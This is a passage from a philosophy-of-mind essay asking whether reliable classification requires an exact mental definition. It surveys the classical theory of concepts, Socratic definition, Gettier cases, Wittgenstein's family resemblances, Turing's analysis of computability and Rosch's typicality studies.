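# Must a concept have an exact definition in the mind? Classification, tacit knowledge and the limits of explicit definitions

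## What would it mean to have a definition in the mind?

A concept, in philosophy and psychology, is what a thinker uses to think about a category and to sort things into it. Someone who has the concept of a tiger can wonder whether tigers swim, expect a tiger to have claws, and pick out the tiger in a row of cages. The extension of a concept is the set of all things that fall under it, which for "tiger" is all tigers. On an old and natural view, a concept contains a definition, and people sort things by checking them against it. Yet people are often very bad at producing the definition even when they are very good at sorting. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that the definition must be in the mind but hidden from the thinker, while others conclude that the concept doesn't contain one.

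They also disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out the main options. Concepts may be mental representations, items in the mind that stand for things roughly as words do. They may be abilities, in which case having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Or they may be abstract objects, the meanings of words, which exist whether or not anybody grasps them. If concepts are abstract, "justice" could have a perfect definition that no human mind has ever contained. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, and the question of whether a definition is stored in the mind applies most directly to that view.

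### Squares and tigers

"Square" is easy to define. A square is a closed plane figure with four sides of equal length and neighbouring sides at right angles. Each condition is necessary, because a figure that fails it is not a square, and together they are sufficient, because any figure that meets them all is one. A list of conditions like this is called a classical definition. Dennis Earl, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, shows how philosophers test such definitions by looking for counterexamples. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes trapezoids, and "a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. A possible counterexample is enough, even if no such figure exists, because the definition states what a square has to be.

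Earl also gives a shorter version, "a four-sided regular figure", and explains "regular" as having all sides the same length. That definition includes every rhombus, because it doesn't require the angles to be equal. A reader who notices the mistake probably does so by picturing a squashed diamond and seeing that it isn't a square. So even in the easiest case, people use their judgement of examples to check the definition.

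Tigers are harder to define. Panu Raatikainen, in the Encyclopedia of the Mind's *Classical Theory of Concepts*, considers a dictionary-style definition: a large, carnivorous, four-footed feline, tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. These conditions are not necessary, because a tiger with three legs or no stripes, or a tame one that eats only vegetables, is still a tiger. They are not sufficient either, because an animal with a quite different inner nature could look exactly like a tiger. Raatikainen suggests that genetic structure and lineage make something a tiger. Perhaps a biologist could build a definition out of those, but it would not help zoo visitors, who identify tigers correctly without ever having examined a tiger's genome.

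An exact definition is any finite rule that settles every case without further judgement. A classical definition with precise conditions, like the one for "square", is one kind. Another is a rule that lists six precisely measurable features and admits anything with at least four of them, so no single feature is necessary. Some classical definitions are not exact. "Black cat" breaks down into "black" and "cat", and both parts have borderline cases. Some classical theorists accept this because they think a definition of a vague word may be as vague as the word. Earl reports that others require a definition to put every possible thing definitely in or out.

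### The argument from reliable sorting

A classifier is any system, human or machine, that assigns cases to categories. A child sorting buttons is one, and so is a spam filter. The case for an exact definition in the mind of a human classifier goes like this:

1. A person sorts cases reliably. Shown tigers and other animals, they say "tiger" to the tigers and to nothing else.
2. Reliable sorting needs a criterion. Without something that separates the tigers from the rest, a long run of correct answers would be luck.
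3. The person does the sorting, so the criterion must be represented in the person.
4. Made complete, so that it covers every case, the criterion is an exact definition.

So whoever sorts reliably has an exact definition in mind.

How strong this conclusion is depends on what "in mind" means. It may mean that the person has a statable definition, one they can put into words. Simply asking people would show that many have one for "square" but hardly anyone has one for "tiger".

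A defender of the argument can instead claim that the definition is tacit, meaning that it is represented in the mind and causes the person's judgements although the person cannot state it. This claim is harder to refute by questioning people, but their answers can also do little to support it, so the defender now needs some evidence about what happens inside a person who is sorting.

There is a much weaker claim in the neighbourhood, which is that some definition merely fits what the person does: an observer could write down a rule whose verdicts match theirs. Such rules are cheap. Any finite record of consistent sorting has one, if only the list of cases with the verdict beside each. A coin-sorting machine with holes of increasing size behaves in accordance with a rule about diameters, and nobody would look for the rule written somewhere inside it. (The philosopher W. V. Quine marked the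 difference by contrasting rules that fit behaviour with rules that guide it.)

If a person classifies things reliably, it follows only that some rule fits their classifications. The argument for a tacit definition also relies on the claim that the person must represent a criterion. Something in the person does have to respond differently to tigers and leopards, just as the size of the holes separates the coins in the coin machine. But it need not be a rule, or have parts that correspond to the conditions in a definition.

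Completing the criterion raises a separate difficulty, because people show their reliability on clear cases, where there is an agreed answer. Someone who always identifies tigers correctly at the zoo may be unable to say whether a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tigress, is a tiger, or whether some remote and very similar ancestor of the tiger was one. Similarly, a rule that people become old on their seventieth birthday and a rule that they become old a day later both give the right answer for a toddler and for a woman of ninety-five, so success with such people does not favour either rule. If somebody then picks a line, they have created the exact definition themselves, and reliable sorting gives no reason to think it was in anyone's mind beforehand. Earl records the reply that vague words do have precise boundaries but people do not know where they lie. Even if that is true, it is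 still an open question whether anything in a speaker's mind marks the exact line between the old and the not old.

### The classical theory of concepts

The classical theory of concepts would make the argument work. Raatikainen points out that it combines two claims, which its supporters and critics often fail to distinguish. The first is that every concept, apart from some basic ones, has a definition in terms of simpler concepts. The second is that anyone who has the concept knows the definition. "Vixen" fits both claims, because it breaks down into "female" and "fox", and a person who did not know that vixens are female foxes would hardly have the concept. "Tiger" is a problem for both, but for different reasons. If biologists had a satisfactory definition by ancestry and genes, the concept would have a definition, but most people would not know it.

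The theory is attractive largely because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, one structure accounts for how people learn a concept, how they sort things with it, and what it refers to. A child who already has the concepts "female" and "fox" learns "vixen" by combining them. To decide whether an animal is a vixen, the child checks whether it is female and a fox. The word refers to exactly those animals that meet both conditions. If all concepts worked like this, reliable sorting would be excellent evidence of a stored definition, because people would sort by applying the definition. The theory also gives philosophers a reason to expect answers when they ask what knowledge or justice is, since each would have a set of defining conditions to find.

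The classical theory defines concepts in terms of simpler ones, and these definitions have to stop somewhere. Since Pascal, in the seventeenth century, philosophers have widely accepted that some concepts are primitive and have no definition. Rationalists said that the mind grasps these by a kind of immediate intuition. Empiricists tied them to simple sensations, so that a person recognises red by having the sensation of red. On either account, people apply primitive concepts without consulting a definition, and they must do so reliably, because every check of a more complex concept depends on it. A classical theorist can therefore claim at most that reliable sorting requires a definition for complex concepts, and must then show that "tiger" is complex in the right way.

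The information people use to sort things may also differ from what determines a concept's reference. Earl cites the philosopher Georges Rey's point that looking like a bird differs from being one. People might sort birds by appearance while a definition they never use determines which things are birds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the representation that refers to things and "conception" for the information a person draws on in sorting and reasoning about them. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a mistaken conception, but the patient's concept still refers to arthritis. Theorists once hoped that a definition would both guide sorting and determine reference. An argument that begins from how people sort bears on the first role but needs further premises to reach a conclusion about the second.

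Earl says that psychologists and cognitive scientists almost universally reject the classical theory, while philosophers such as Frank Jackson and Christopher Peacocke have defended qualified versions of it. The theory lasted so long partly because of where philosophy began.

### Socrates and the priority of definition

In several of Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks someone what a virtue is and finds fault with every answer. The general Laches says that a courageous man stays in the ranks and does not run away. Socrates mentions other kinds of courageous conduct and asks what all courageous conduct has in common. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over a hired labourer's death and is certain that this is pious. Socrates asks him for the one form that makes all pious actions pious, so that he can use it as a model for judging any action. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reports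 that an acquaintance, who turns out to be a version of himself, keeps asking how he can know which speeches are beautiful when he cannot say what the beautiful is.

Scholars see behind that last question the priority of definition, the principle that a person who does not know what F is cannot know of anything that it is F. The philosopher Peter Geach attacked this principle in 1966 as the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach found in Socrates. Proposition (A) is that nobody knows they are applying a term "T" correctly unless they know what it is to be T, in the sense of being able to state a general criterion. Proposition (B) is that listing examples of T things does not help anyone learn what "T" means.

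Geach thought that (B) followed from (A), and Green (2023) reconstructs his reasoning in *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy*. People who have the criterion do not need examples to find it, while those who lack it cannot, by (A), know that their examples are genuine, so an inquiry based on examples could never start.

Geach objected that (A) is plainly false. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", he wrote, and a set of examples may explain a term better than a formal definition does. People who broadly agree on the examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to test an example. The discussion is hopeless only when they agree on neither. Under (A), the knower must be able to state the criterion, so Geach's objection is to statable definitions, and someone who believed in tacit ones could accept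 it.

Many of the replies concern whether Socrates held the principle at all. Gregory Vlastos and John Beversluis confined it to a few dialogues that they dated later than the rest. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith took Socrates to mean that expert judgement of every case requires a definition, while ordinary people may know particular instances without one. Green argues that Socrates asks for definitions where someone has made a controversial claim, as Euthyphro has. Wolfsdorf is not persuaded by the softer readings, because in the *Hippias Major* Socrates was passing ordinary judgements on ordinary speeches and went away angry with himself, which he had no reason to do if he thought he knew the ordinary cases.

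Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato held the principle but denies that it does any harm. Knowledge, for Plato, is *epistēmē*, which requires being able to explain what one knows, so it is unsurprising that nobody knows an action to be courageous without an account of courage. People can still believe it with good reason. An inquirer can collect likely examples, look for what they share, and then use the result to discard any that don't belong. (B) therefore does not follow from (A), and without (B) there is no fallacy. The logic seems right. The argument also makes (A) much less troubling as a claim about minds, because a person can sort actions perfectly well using true beliefs, and Plato's standard for knowledge implies nothing about what those beliefs rest on.

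Wolfsdorf thinks Geach's worry is still partly justified. A scientist who generalises from samples needs most of them to be genuine, and Socrates has no such reliable set of samples. He also rarely tries this method. Wolfsdorf counts twenty-five definitions in six dialogues, and Socrates lines up examples and asks what they have in common only in the exchange with Laches. Mostly he tests a proposal against general assumptions, such as that courage is always something fine, and Wolfsdorf finds no compelling reason in the dialogues to believe these assumptions are true.

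In *Socrates, the 'What is F-ness?' Question, and the Priority of Definition*, Clark (2022) argues that Socrates' question can introduce two types of investigation, one conceptual and one causal. Asking what courage is might mean asking what it is to be courageous, or asking what makes people courageous. According to Clark, distinguishing these two questions removes the apparent conflict between the priority of definition and Socrates' reliance on examples.

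Irwin (2024), in *The Place of Concepts in Socratic Inquiry*, discusses an ancient version of the complaint by the orator Theopompus, who took Plato to be saying that people who cannot define their words mean nothing by them, and who thought this obviously wrong. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus replied that Theopompus had confused using a preconception with articulating it. Everyone has some notion of health and talks sensibly about it, but Hippocrates still had work to do. Irwin adds that competent speakers may be unable to state the general rules that make their usage appropriate, because the rules are complex. Such speakers could still have a tacit definition. But Irwin, following Aristotle, thinks Socrates wanted what Aristotle called a real definition, an account of courage itself rather than of the rules for using the word. A real definition of gold, for example, would distinguish it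 from shiny yellow metal that only looks like it. Finding such a definition may take a good deal of inquiry, and people can talk about gold, and mostly identify it correctly, long before anyone finds one.

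## Why do most attempts at exact definition fail, and why do some succeed?

Modern philosophers have spent far more effort on defining knowledge than on defining courage or piety. Their attempts show how definitions fail, because each proposed definition misclassified a specific example that nearly everyone could judge.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

For a long time, the standard definition of knowledge was justified true belief. Each of the three conditions looks necessary. Nobody can know that Paris is in Spain, because it isn't true, and nobody can know something they don't believe. A gambler who picks the winning horse at random doesn't know that it will win, because the gambler has no good reason to think so. The definition also implies that the three conditions together are enough.

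Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because it is made true by the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

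Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence give a more everyday case in their chapter *Concepts* (2003). Henry turns on the television to watch the Wimbledon final, sees McEnroe beat Connors, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The cameras have failed, and the network is showing last year's match. Meanwhile, McEnroe is beating Connors again in this year's final. Henry's belief is justified and true, but few people would say that he knows McEnroe is the champion.

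Gettier points out that Smith inferred his true belief from a false one, that Jones would get the job. This suggests a repaired definition, in which knowledge is justified true belief that does not rest on anything false. The extra condition rules out Smith's belief as knowledge, and also that of Henry, who wrongly assumes that he is watching this year's match.

It doesn't deal with a later example, which Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, takes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. To look prosperous, the people of a region have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn. A driver who doesn't know this looks at a real barn and thinks, "That's a fine barn." The driver hasn't inferred this from a false belief, or perhaps from any belief at all. Most philosophers have still judged that the driver doesn't know it is a barn, although some disagree.

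One could repair the definition again by requiring a reliable method. The driver's eyesight is a reliable guide to barns in most places, but not here. But it is unclear how large "here" is. The driver is reliable within this one field but not across the whole region, so someone has to judge which area matters, and the definition is no longer exact. Requiring instead that the belief not be true by luck handles all three examples, but it is also inexact, because deciding what counts as luck is about as hard as deciding what counts as knowledge.

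Philosophers have spent decades trying to define knowledge, in a cycle Brian Weatherson called "the analysis of knowledge merry-go-round". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have written dozens of papers without agreeing on a definition. Ordinary words are hard to define too. Margolis and Laurence question whether "bachelor" means "unmarried man" by asking whether the Pope is a bachelor, and whether a gay man is one if he is in a long and faithful relationship with someone he has not married.

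The people who rejected these definitions largely agreed about the examples. They could tell cases of knowledge from cases of lucky belief, but repeatedly failed to say what the difference was. Someone who believes in tacit definitions may think each counterexample reveals a little more of the definition, but philosophers would have had the same experience if there were no definition to find. Choosing between these readings requires explaining the failures, and there are four well-known candidate explanations.

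### Wittgenstein on games

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the things a word covers often have no single feature in common. In sections 66 and 67 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), his example is the word "game", which covers board games, card games, ball games and others. Chess has a winner and a loser, but there is neither when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it. Patience has only one player. Ring-a-ring o' roses is amusing and involves hardly any skill. Each kind of game resembles some of the others, much as some members of a family may share a nose and others a way of walking, with no one feature common to them all. Wittgenstein called these overlapping similarities family resemblances.

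If he is right, "game" has no classical definition, since there is no interesting condition that every game meets. It could still have an exact definition of another kind, such as a rule that requires any four of six listed features. Wittgenstein considered joining the features with "or", but dismissed this as playing with words. He gave a better reason for doubt in section 68, which is that the ordinary concept has no fixed boundary, though people can draw one for a special purpose. Many different rules would classify all existing games the same way but differ on games invented later, and past use of the word doesn't seem to favour any one of these rules.

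Some philosophers think Wittgenstein gave up too soon. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as, roughly, a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to hit it with a stick. The definition covers a surprising number of games, but it doesn't seem to cover ring-a-ring o' roses, in which the players aren't trying to achieve anything that the rules make harder. A defender can reply that ring-a-ring o' roses is not really a game, but this protects the definition by changing the ordinary meaning of "game".

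Wittgenstein also asked what is in the mind of someone who knows what a game is but cannot say it. In section 75, which Shawver prints with a commentary in *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, he asks whether this knowledge is "somehow equivalent to an unformulated definition". If it were, he suggests, a person who heard the right definition should recognise it as what they had known all along. His alternative is that the person's explanations express the knowledge completely. In giving them, the person describes various games, shows how to make up others by analogy, and mentions things they would hardly count as games.

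In section 71, Wittgenstein rejects the view that people give examples only because they can't find the hidden rule. Someone who points and says "stand roughly there" has given a perfectly good instruction without having an exact boundary in mind. He thinks that examples of games work similarly. The teacher offers them for the learner to use in a certain way, not as hints at a hidden common feature. In section 73 he allows that a person might have a mental picture of a leaf in general, but the same picture could serve as a sample of all leaves or of one particular shape, and only the person's use of it determines which.

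Recognising a definition gives little evidence that it was already in the mind. Many philosophers recognised "justified true belief" as what they meant by knowledge, then changed their minds when they heard about Smith's coins. Recognition apparently involves checking a definition against some examples and finding no problem. Failing to recognise a definition proves little either, if the definition is tacit. Margolis and Laurence note that Georges Rey and Christopher Peacocke have suggested that definitions may be inaccessible to introspection. Wittgenstein's argument works best against definitions that people would acknowledge as their own, and he offers no direct evidence about what causes their judgements. Shawver compares the knowledge to judging whether one's boss is in a good enough mood to be asked for a raise. People learn to do this without knowing their criteria, and perhaps without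 having any that a formula could capture.

### Concepts without parts

Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can find the parts of a concept like "tiger" because it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view conceptual atomism. It applies to concepts roughly the size of a single word, and allows that "striped tiger" is built from "striped" and "tiger". On Fodor's account, the mental symbol for tigers refers to tigers because of a lawlike connection between the symbol and the animals. A person may believe that tigers are striped, feline and dangerous, but these beliefs are not parts of the concept.

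Some experimental evidence also suggests that people don't understand words through definitions. Philosophers and linguists have often defined "convince" as "cause to believe". If people understood the word through that definition, "convince" should take more mental work than "believe", because it would contain that concept and something more. Margolis and Laurence report that experimenters have looked for this extra work and never found it, and that children's word learning shows no trace of definitions either. They allow that the experiments may not be subtle enough. It is also possible that the mind stores a familiar combination as a single unit, in which case people would have the definition but could use it without the extra work of going through its parts.

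Atomism is a theory of what makes a concept refer to something, and it leaves open how people recognise tigers. Many things can bring the tiger symbol to mind, such as stripes, a sign on the cage or a zookeeper's word, and Fodor counts none of them as part of the concept. Even a tacit definition could connect the symbol to the animals in this way. So if Fodor is right, the concept "tiger" contains no definition, but how people sort tigers from other animals still needs explaining.

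Frisby denies that conceptual analysis has been a failure. In Frisby's view, analysis must end somewhere, but it can end in a web of concepts that help to define one another rather than in primitive concepts. Knowledge, justification and evidence may well form such a web. But a person could use the web to sort things only if they could apply at least one of its concepts by some other means.

### Elms, beeches and experts

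Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that what determines a word's extension is partly outside the speaker's head. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemical make-up of water, an English speaker and their double on that planet could have had exactly the same ideas in mind when they said "water". Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids. He also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought of each as just a big deciduous tree, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart.

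Margolis and Laurence say this causes two problems for definitions, ignorance and error. People had the concept of gold long before they knew about its atomic number, which is what makes something gold. They also had the concept of plague when they thought plague was a punishment for sin. If that belief had been part of the definition, a medieval priest and a modern doctor who argued about the cause of plague would have been talking about different things. Even very basic beliefs can be wrong. Putnam suggested that we might discover that cats are robots controlled from Mars. That would be a surprising discovery about cats, so "animal" can't be part of what "cat" means. "The shortest distance between two points" also seemed a safe definition of a straight line until physicists found that space is not Euclidean.

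Kripke made a similar argument about names. Suppose that all somebody knows about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, and suppose that an unknown man called Schmitt did the work and Gödel stole it. When that person used the name "Gödel", it would still refer to Gödel, not Schmitt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later experimenters have questioned whether everyone shares this intuition.

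This is a good explanation of why people can't define "gold" or "tiger" by looking inward. The information isn't there, so they need a chemist or a biologist. It works less well for "knowledge" and "game", where there is no obvious hidden substance to investigate and no profession whose verdict everybody accepts. Even for substances, discovering what something is made of doesn't always determine how its name is used. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and people went on calling both of them jade, though they could have reserved the word for one.

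The elm example is about a person who cannot sort the trees at all, so it doesn't show how someone who can sort them does it. A forester may use the bark and the leaves, and may even have a rule about them. Putnam's argument implies that this rule, however reliable, doesn't decide which trees are elms and could be wrong about an odd specimen.

### Boundaries that nobody can know

The fourth and last explanation concerns vague words. Removing grains of sand from a heap one at a time eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain seems to make the difference. In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson defended the view that one grain does make the difference and that nobody can know which. This view is called epistemicism because it treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance.

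Part of the argument for unknown boundaries is logical. Suppose the sentence "that is a heap" is neither true nor false of some borderline pile. If the pile were a heap, the sentence would be true. It isn't true, so the pile is not a heap. But if the pile were not a heap, the sentence would be false. It isn't false, so it is not the case that the pile is not a heap, which contradicts the first conclusion. Anyone who still wants to say that the sentence is neither true nor false has to reject part of this reasoning, and Williamson thought it was better to accept unknown boundaries.

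Williamson explained this ignorance by arguing that the boundary of "heap" depends on how the whole community uses the word. If people had used it slightly differently, the boundary would have been a grain or two away, and nobody would have noticed. So a person who named the right number of grains could easily have been wrong while feeling just as confident. They would be right by luck, like Smith with his coins, and would not know where the boundary is. Many philosophers find it incredible that ordinary, careless use could pick out one particular grain. Williamson replied that meaning may depend on use in ways too complicated for anyone to trace.

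Epistemicism would explain why no one can give an exact definition of "heap" or "old", but not why the definition of knowledge failed. Nearly everyone agrees that Smith, in the coins example, doesn't know, so his case isn't borderline in the way a pile of thirty grains is. The definition still wrongly counts his belief as knowledge.

Epistemicism also would not support the view that exact definitions exist in the mind. According to Williamson, the habits of millions of speakers together fix the boundary of a word like "heap", and no speaker can know where it lies. "Heap" would then have an exact extension even though nobody has an exact definition of it.

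### Circles and computable functions

Some attempts at exact definition have worked. A reader who replied to Muehlhauser's essay remembered drawing and recognising circles for years as a child before learning that a circle is the set of points in a plane at the same distance from a centre. The definition is correct, though the child plainly hadn't been using it to draw or recognise circles.

The mathematical definition of a circle is exact partly because it is built from exact notions of point, plane and distance. But mathematicians have also narrowed the concept. People call a wobbly crayon ring a circle, although no drawn line meets the mathematical definition. The definition succeeds because mathematicians accept that such a drawing is only roughly a circle. Philosophers trying to define knowledge did not have the same freedom, since nobody set Smith's case aside by saying that he only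 roughly failed to know.

Computability is a more impressive success, because the definition was much harder to foresee. People had followed mechanical procedures such as long division for centuries. Informally, a function from numbers to numbers is computable if a person with unlimited time and paper could work out its value for any input by following a finite list of explicit instructions, without using any ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing proposed an exact definition.

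*Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith, 2010) describes how Turing began with the limits of a person doing a calculation. The person can use only a finite number of basic symbols, since with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a limited part of their work at once, and they cannot jump arbitrarily far within it without losing their place. Turing then described a simple machine that works under similar limits, reading and writing symbols on a tape divided into squares. A function is Turing-computable if some such machine computes it. Alonzo Church and others had taken a different approach and arrived at the recursive functions, which proved to be exactly the Turing-computable ones. Church's Thesis is the claim that these are also the functions that are computable in the informal sense.

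Two familiar reasons for believing the thesis are that nobody has found a counterexample and that several quite different attempts to make the notion exact have all picked out the same functions. Proposed definitions of knowledge have never converged like this. Smith's *Squeezing arguments* (2010) says that these reasons fall short of a proof, and discusses an argument that might provide one.

### The squeezing argument

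A proof that an informal notion matches an exact one seems impossible, since one side of the comparison is vague. The logician Georg Kreisel found a way around this in the 1960s. Call the informal notion I. The first step is to find an exact notion S that is clearly sufficient for I, and the second is to find an exact notion N that is clearly necessary for it. Writing |I| for the extension of I, this gives:

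|S| ⊆ |I| ⊆ |N|

The first two steps are unremarkable. Every man over seven foot is tall, and every tall man is over five foot, but people can still disagree about many of the heights in between. The third step is to prove, as an ordinary mathematical theorem, that everything that is N is also S. This leaves no cases in between, so all three extensions must be the same.

Kreisel applied this to logical validity for arguments written in the language of first-order logic, which has symbols for words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". Informally, an argument is valid if there is no way of reinterpreting its other words, and no way the world might be, that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This is somewhat vague because it doesn't settle which collections of objects a reinterpretation may use, or how big they may be. Here S is having a proof in a standard system of rules.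 The rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so any argument with a proof is valid. N is having no counterexample when the argument is read as being about the natural numbers. An argument with such a counterexample isn't valid, so every valid argument meets N. The proof that first-order logic is complete also shows that every argument that meets N has a proof, so the vagueness about big collections makes no difference to which arguments are valid.

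Smith thinks the same can be done for computability. The sufficient condition is being a recursive function, since anybody with enough time and paper could follow the program for one. The necessary condition is harder to state, because Turing's tape is too restrictive. People who calculate on paper add new sheets and throw old ones away. Smith therefore uses a much looser description worked out by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii. Symbols sit in cells, which may form any network, and the network can change shape during the calculation. The only requirements are that the alphabet and the instructions are finite, that each cell has a limited number of links to others, and that each step alters a patch of limited size within a limited distance of the last one. The limits can be as large as one likes, so a single step might rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy.

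A mechanical procedure that breaks these rules is hard to imagine, because whoever carried it out would need unlimited powers of discrimination or attention. So every function that is computable in the informal sense meets the condition. The squeeze is completed by the theorem that every function that meets the condition is recursive. Since everything involved is finite, we can give each state of the calculation a code number, and getting from one code number to the next is a simple recursive calculation.

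Timothy Chow doubted that such arguments prove as much as they seem to. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), a discussion among logicians, Chow said that only reasoning about the exact notions is mathematical. To reach a conclusion about the informal notion, one must also affirm that the exact ones stand in the right relation to it. Richard Heck replied that reasoning about the informal notion can be mathematical too, since mathematicians proved things about continuity well before they had a rigorous definition of it. Another contributor accepted much of this but asked whether one can prove, in the same sense, that one's assumptions about the informal notion are correct. The remaining risk seems to be that they are not. For computability this risk is small, because the assumptions are very weak.

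### Uncovering a definition or replacing a concept

Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, explain that Kreisel defended what he called an old-fashioned idea, that one gets definitions by analysing intuitive notions and writing down their properties. He said that a traditional notion looks hopelessly ambiguous at first, but that a few distinctions are often enough to produce a decisive result. *Human-Effective Computability* notes that Kreisel later counted Turing's analysis as a particularly successful example.

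Rudolf Carnap instead described such cases as explication, in which one replaces an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes better. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, reasonably simple and similar to the old one, though the two needn't match everywhere. One of his examples was "fish", which people used to apply to whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that supports more true generalizations about the animals it covers. Excluding whales doesn't count against the new concept, because zoologists gave up the old classification in exchange for something more useful. In conceptual analysis, by contrast, a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and this difference in standards must explain some of the difference in success.

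Smith's position is between these two. He distinguishes people's first, jumbled ideas about computing from the idealised but still informal notion of a step-by-step procedure, and both from Turing's exact notion. The jumbled ideas don't settle whether "can be computed" means by a human being or by any possible machine, or whether a calculation that would outlast the universe counts. The squeezing argument can't begin until somebody has answered these questions, and Smith thinks other answers would have been possible. Logicians also disagree about validity, since some require the premises to be relevant to the conclusion and reject the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Smith therefore criticises Hartry Field for presenting Kreisel's argument as a result about intuitive validity. On Smith's account, only the step from the jumbled ideas to the idealised notion involves some choice.

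This seems the most accurate description, and it means that a person can accept principles that settle every case without having worked out the rule they imply. Suppose that a mathematician in 1930 had already settled on the idealised notion of a procedure. If the squeeze works, that notion had an exact extension, but the mathematician still didn't have Turing's definition. Connecting the two required a new idea and a theorem. It would be a stretch to say that the mathematician had the definition tacitly, just as it would be to say that a person who accepts the axioms of geometry tacitly knows all the theorems.

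Turing's definition determines whether any given function is computable, but it would also have been little use as a test for sorting functions. In the same paper he proved that no mechanical method can tell, for every machine of his type, whether it will go on producing digits for ever or get stuck. It follows that no general method can check whether a given set of instructions computes a value for every input.

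### Do philosophers who analyse concepts assume definitions in the head?

Muehlhauser's essay attacks conceptual analysis, the practice of proposing definitions and testing them against intuitive examples. He argues that the brain doesn't store concepts as necessary and sufficient conditions, so philosophers who consult their intuitions to find such conditions are looking for something that isn't there. His evidence is mostly psychological and includes experiments in which people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others.

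Few philosophers say they are studying the brain, but Muehlhauser claims that they depend on assumptions about it. He relies on William Ramsey, who argued in 1992 that these assumptions are built into the method. Analysts expect a good definition to be short, usually a few conditions joined by "and", and to have no intuitive counterexamples. A definition can meet both expectations only if people's intuitive judgements exactly match some small set of properties. That is an assumption about how people judge, and Ramsey thought psychologists had shown it to be false. *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* argues more generally that anyone who defends the method of possible cases needs some account, however abstract, of what happens in our minds when we use it.

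The reader who brought up circles thought that this missed the point, because the definition states a necessary and sufficient condition even if a child recognises circles by their similarity to other circles. The same reader offered definitions of birds and fish, defining fish as aquatic vertebrates that have gills and lack limbs with digits. The reader argued that even a rule that is right 99 per cent of the time could be used to correct somebody who thinks whales are fish. Another commenter asked how the rule would classify the animals that were evolving into amphibians, and whether a fish ever gave birth to a creature that was not a fish.

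Another reader distinguished the claim that minds encode concepts as necessary and sufficient conditions from the claim that minds can work with such conditions. Mathematicians need only the second to be true. They can prove things about primes without a theory of how the brain represents a prime, and this reader wondered why philosophers should be worse off. Similarly, a further commenter pointed out that a juror who has to decide whether a defendant knew about a crime, and then justify the answer, needs a better reason than that the neuron for "yes" was more active.

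Muehlhauser accepted most of this. He said he had no objection to definitions that people stipulate because they are useful, and was criticising only philosophers who think they are discovering the concepts already in our heads. So the dispute became partly about what philosophers have been doing. One commenter held that Plato was trying to improve people's concepts, not describe them. Muehlhauser cited Christian Nimtz, who says that an analyst can look for the conditions under which we apply a word without expecting them to be tidy.

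Muehlhauser's original argument still has a gap, even against its narrower target. If Ramsey is right, analysts need a short definition that fits people's judgements, but the brain doesn't have to store and use it. The definition of a circle fits a mathematician's judgements even if it played no part in producing them, so discovering that the brain stores no definitions would not prove that analysts had nothing to find. The better evidence against a short definition of knowledge is that many clever people, whose intuitions mostly agreed, have looked for one since 1963 and have not found it.

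## Do people's judgements look as if they come from a definition?

Jurors sometimes have to sort cases by a definition. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (2024), the psychologist James Hampton recalls serving on a London jury in a trial for receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors that they could convict only if they were sure that the defendant had possessed the property, that somebody had already stolen it, and that the defendant knew it was stolen.

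Even if it is hard to decide what a defendant knew, a definition like this has observable effects on people's judgements. Anyone who meets all three conditions is guilty, and nobody who meets them is a better example of guilt than anyone else who does. A juror who heard the same evidence again a month later ought to reach the same verdict, and could explain it by going through the conditions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have looked for similar effects in how people sort fruit, furniture and vehicles.

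### Doggy dogs

Many of these experiments measure typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge a member to be. Eleanor Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, gave 209 American students lists of 50 to 60 members for each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, tools and toys. The students rated each item from 1, for a very good example, to 7, for one that fitted very badly or did not belong at all. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which a person would prefer to own.

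The students treated this as a sensible question and seemed to agree about the answers. When Rosch split them randomly into two halves, the correlation between the halves' average ratings was at least 0.97 in every category, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rosch had already found that the ratings also predict how quickly people confirm sentences such as "a robin is a bird".

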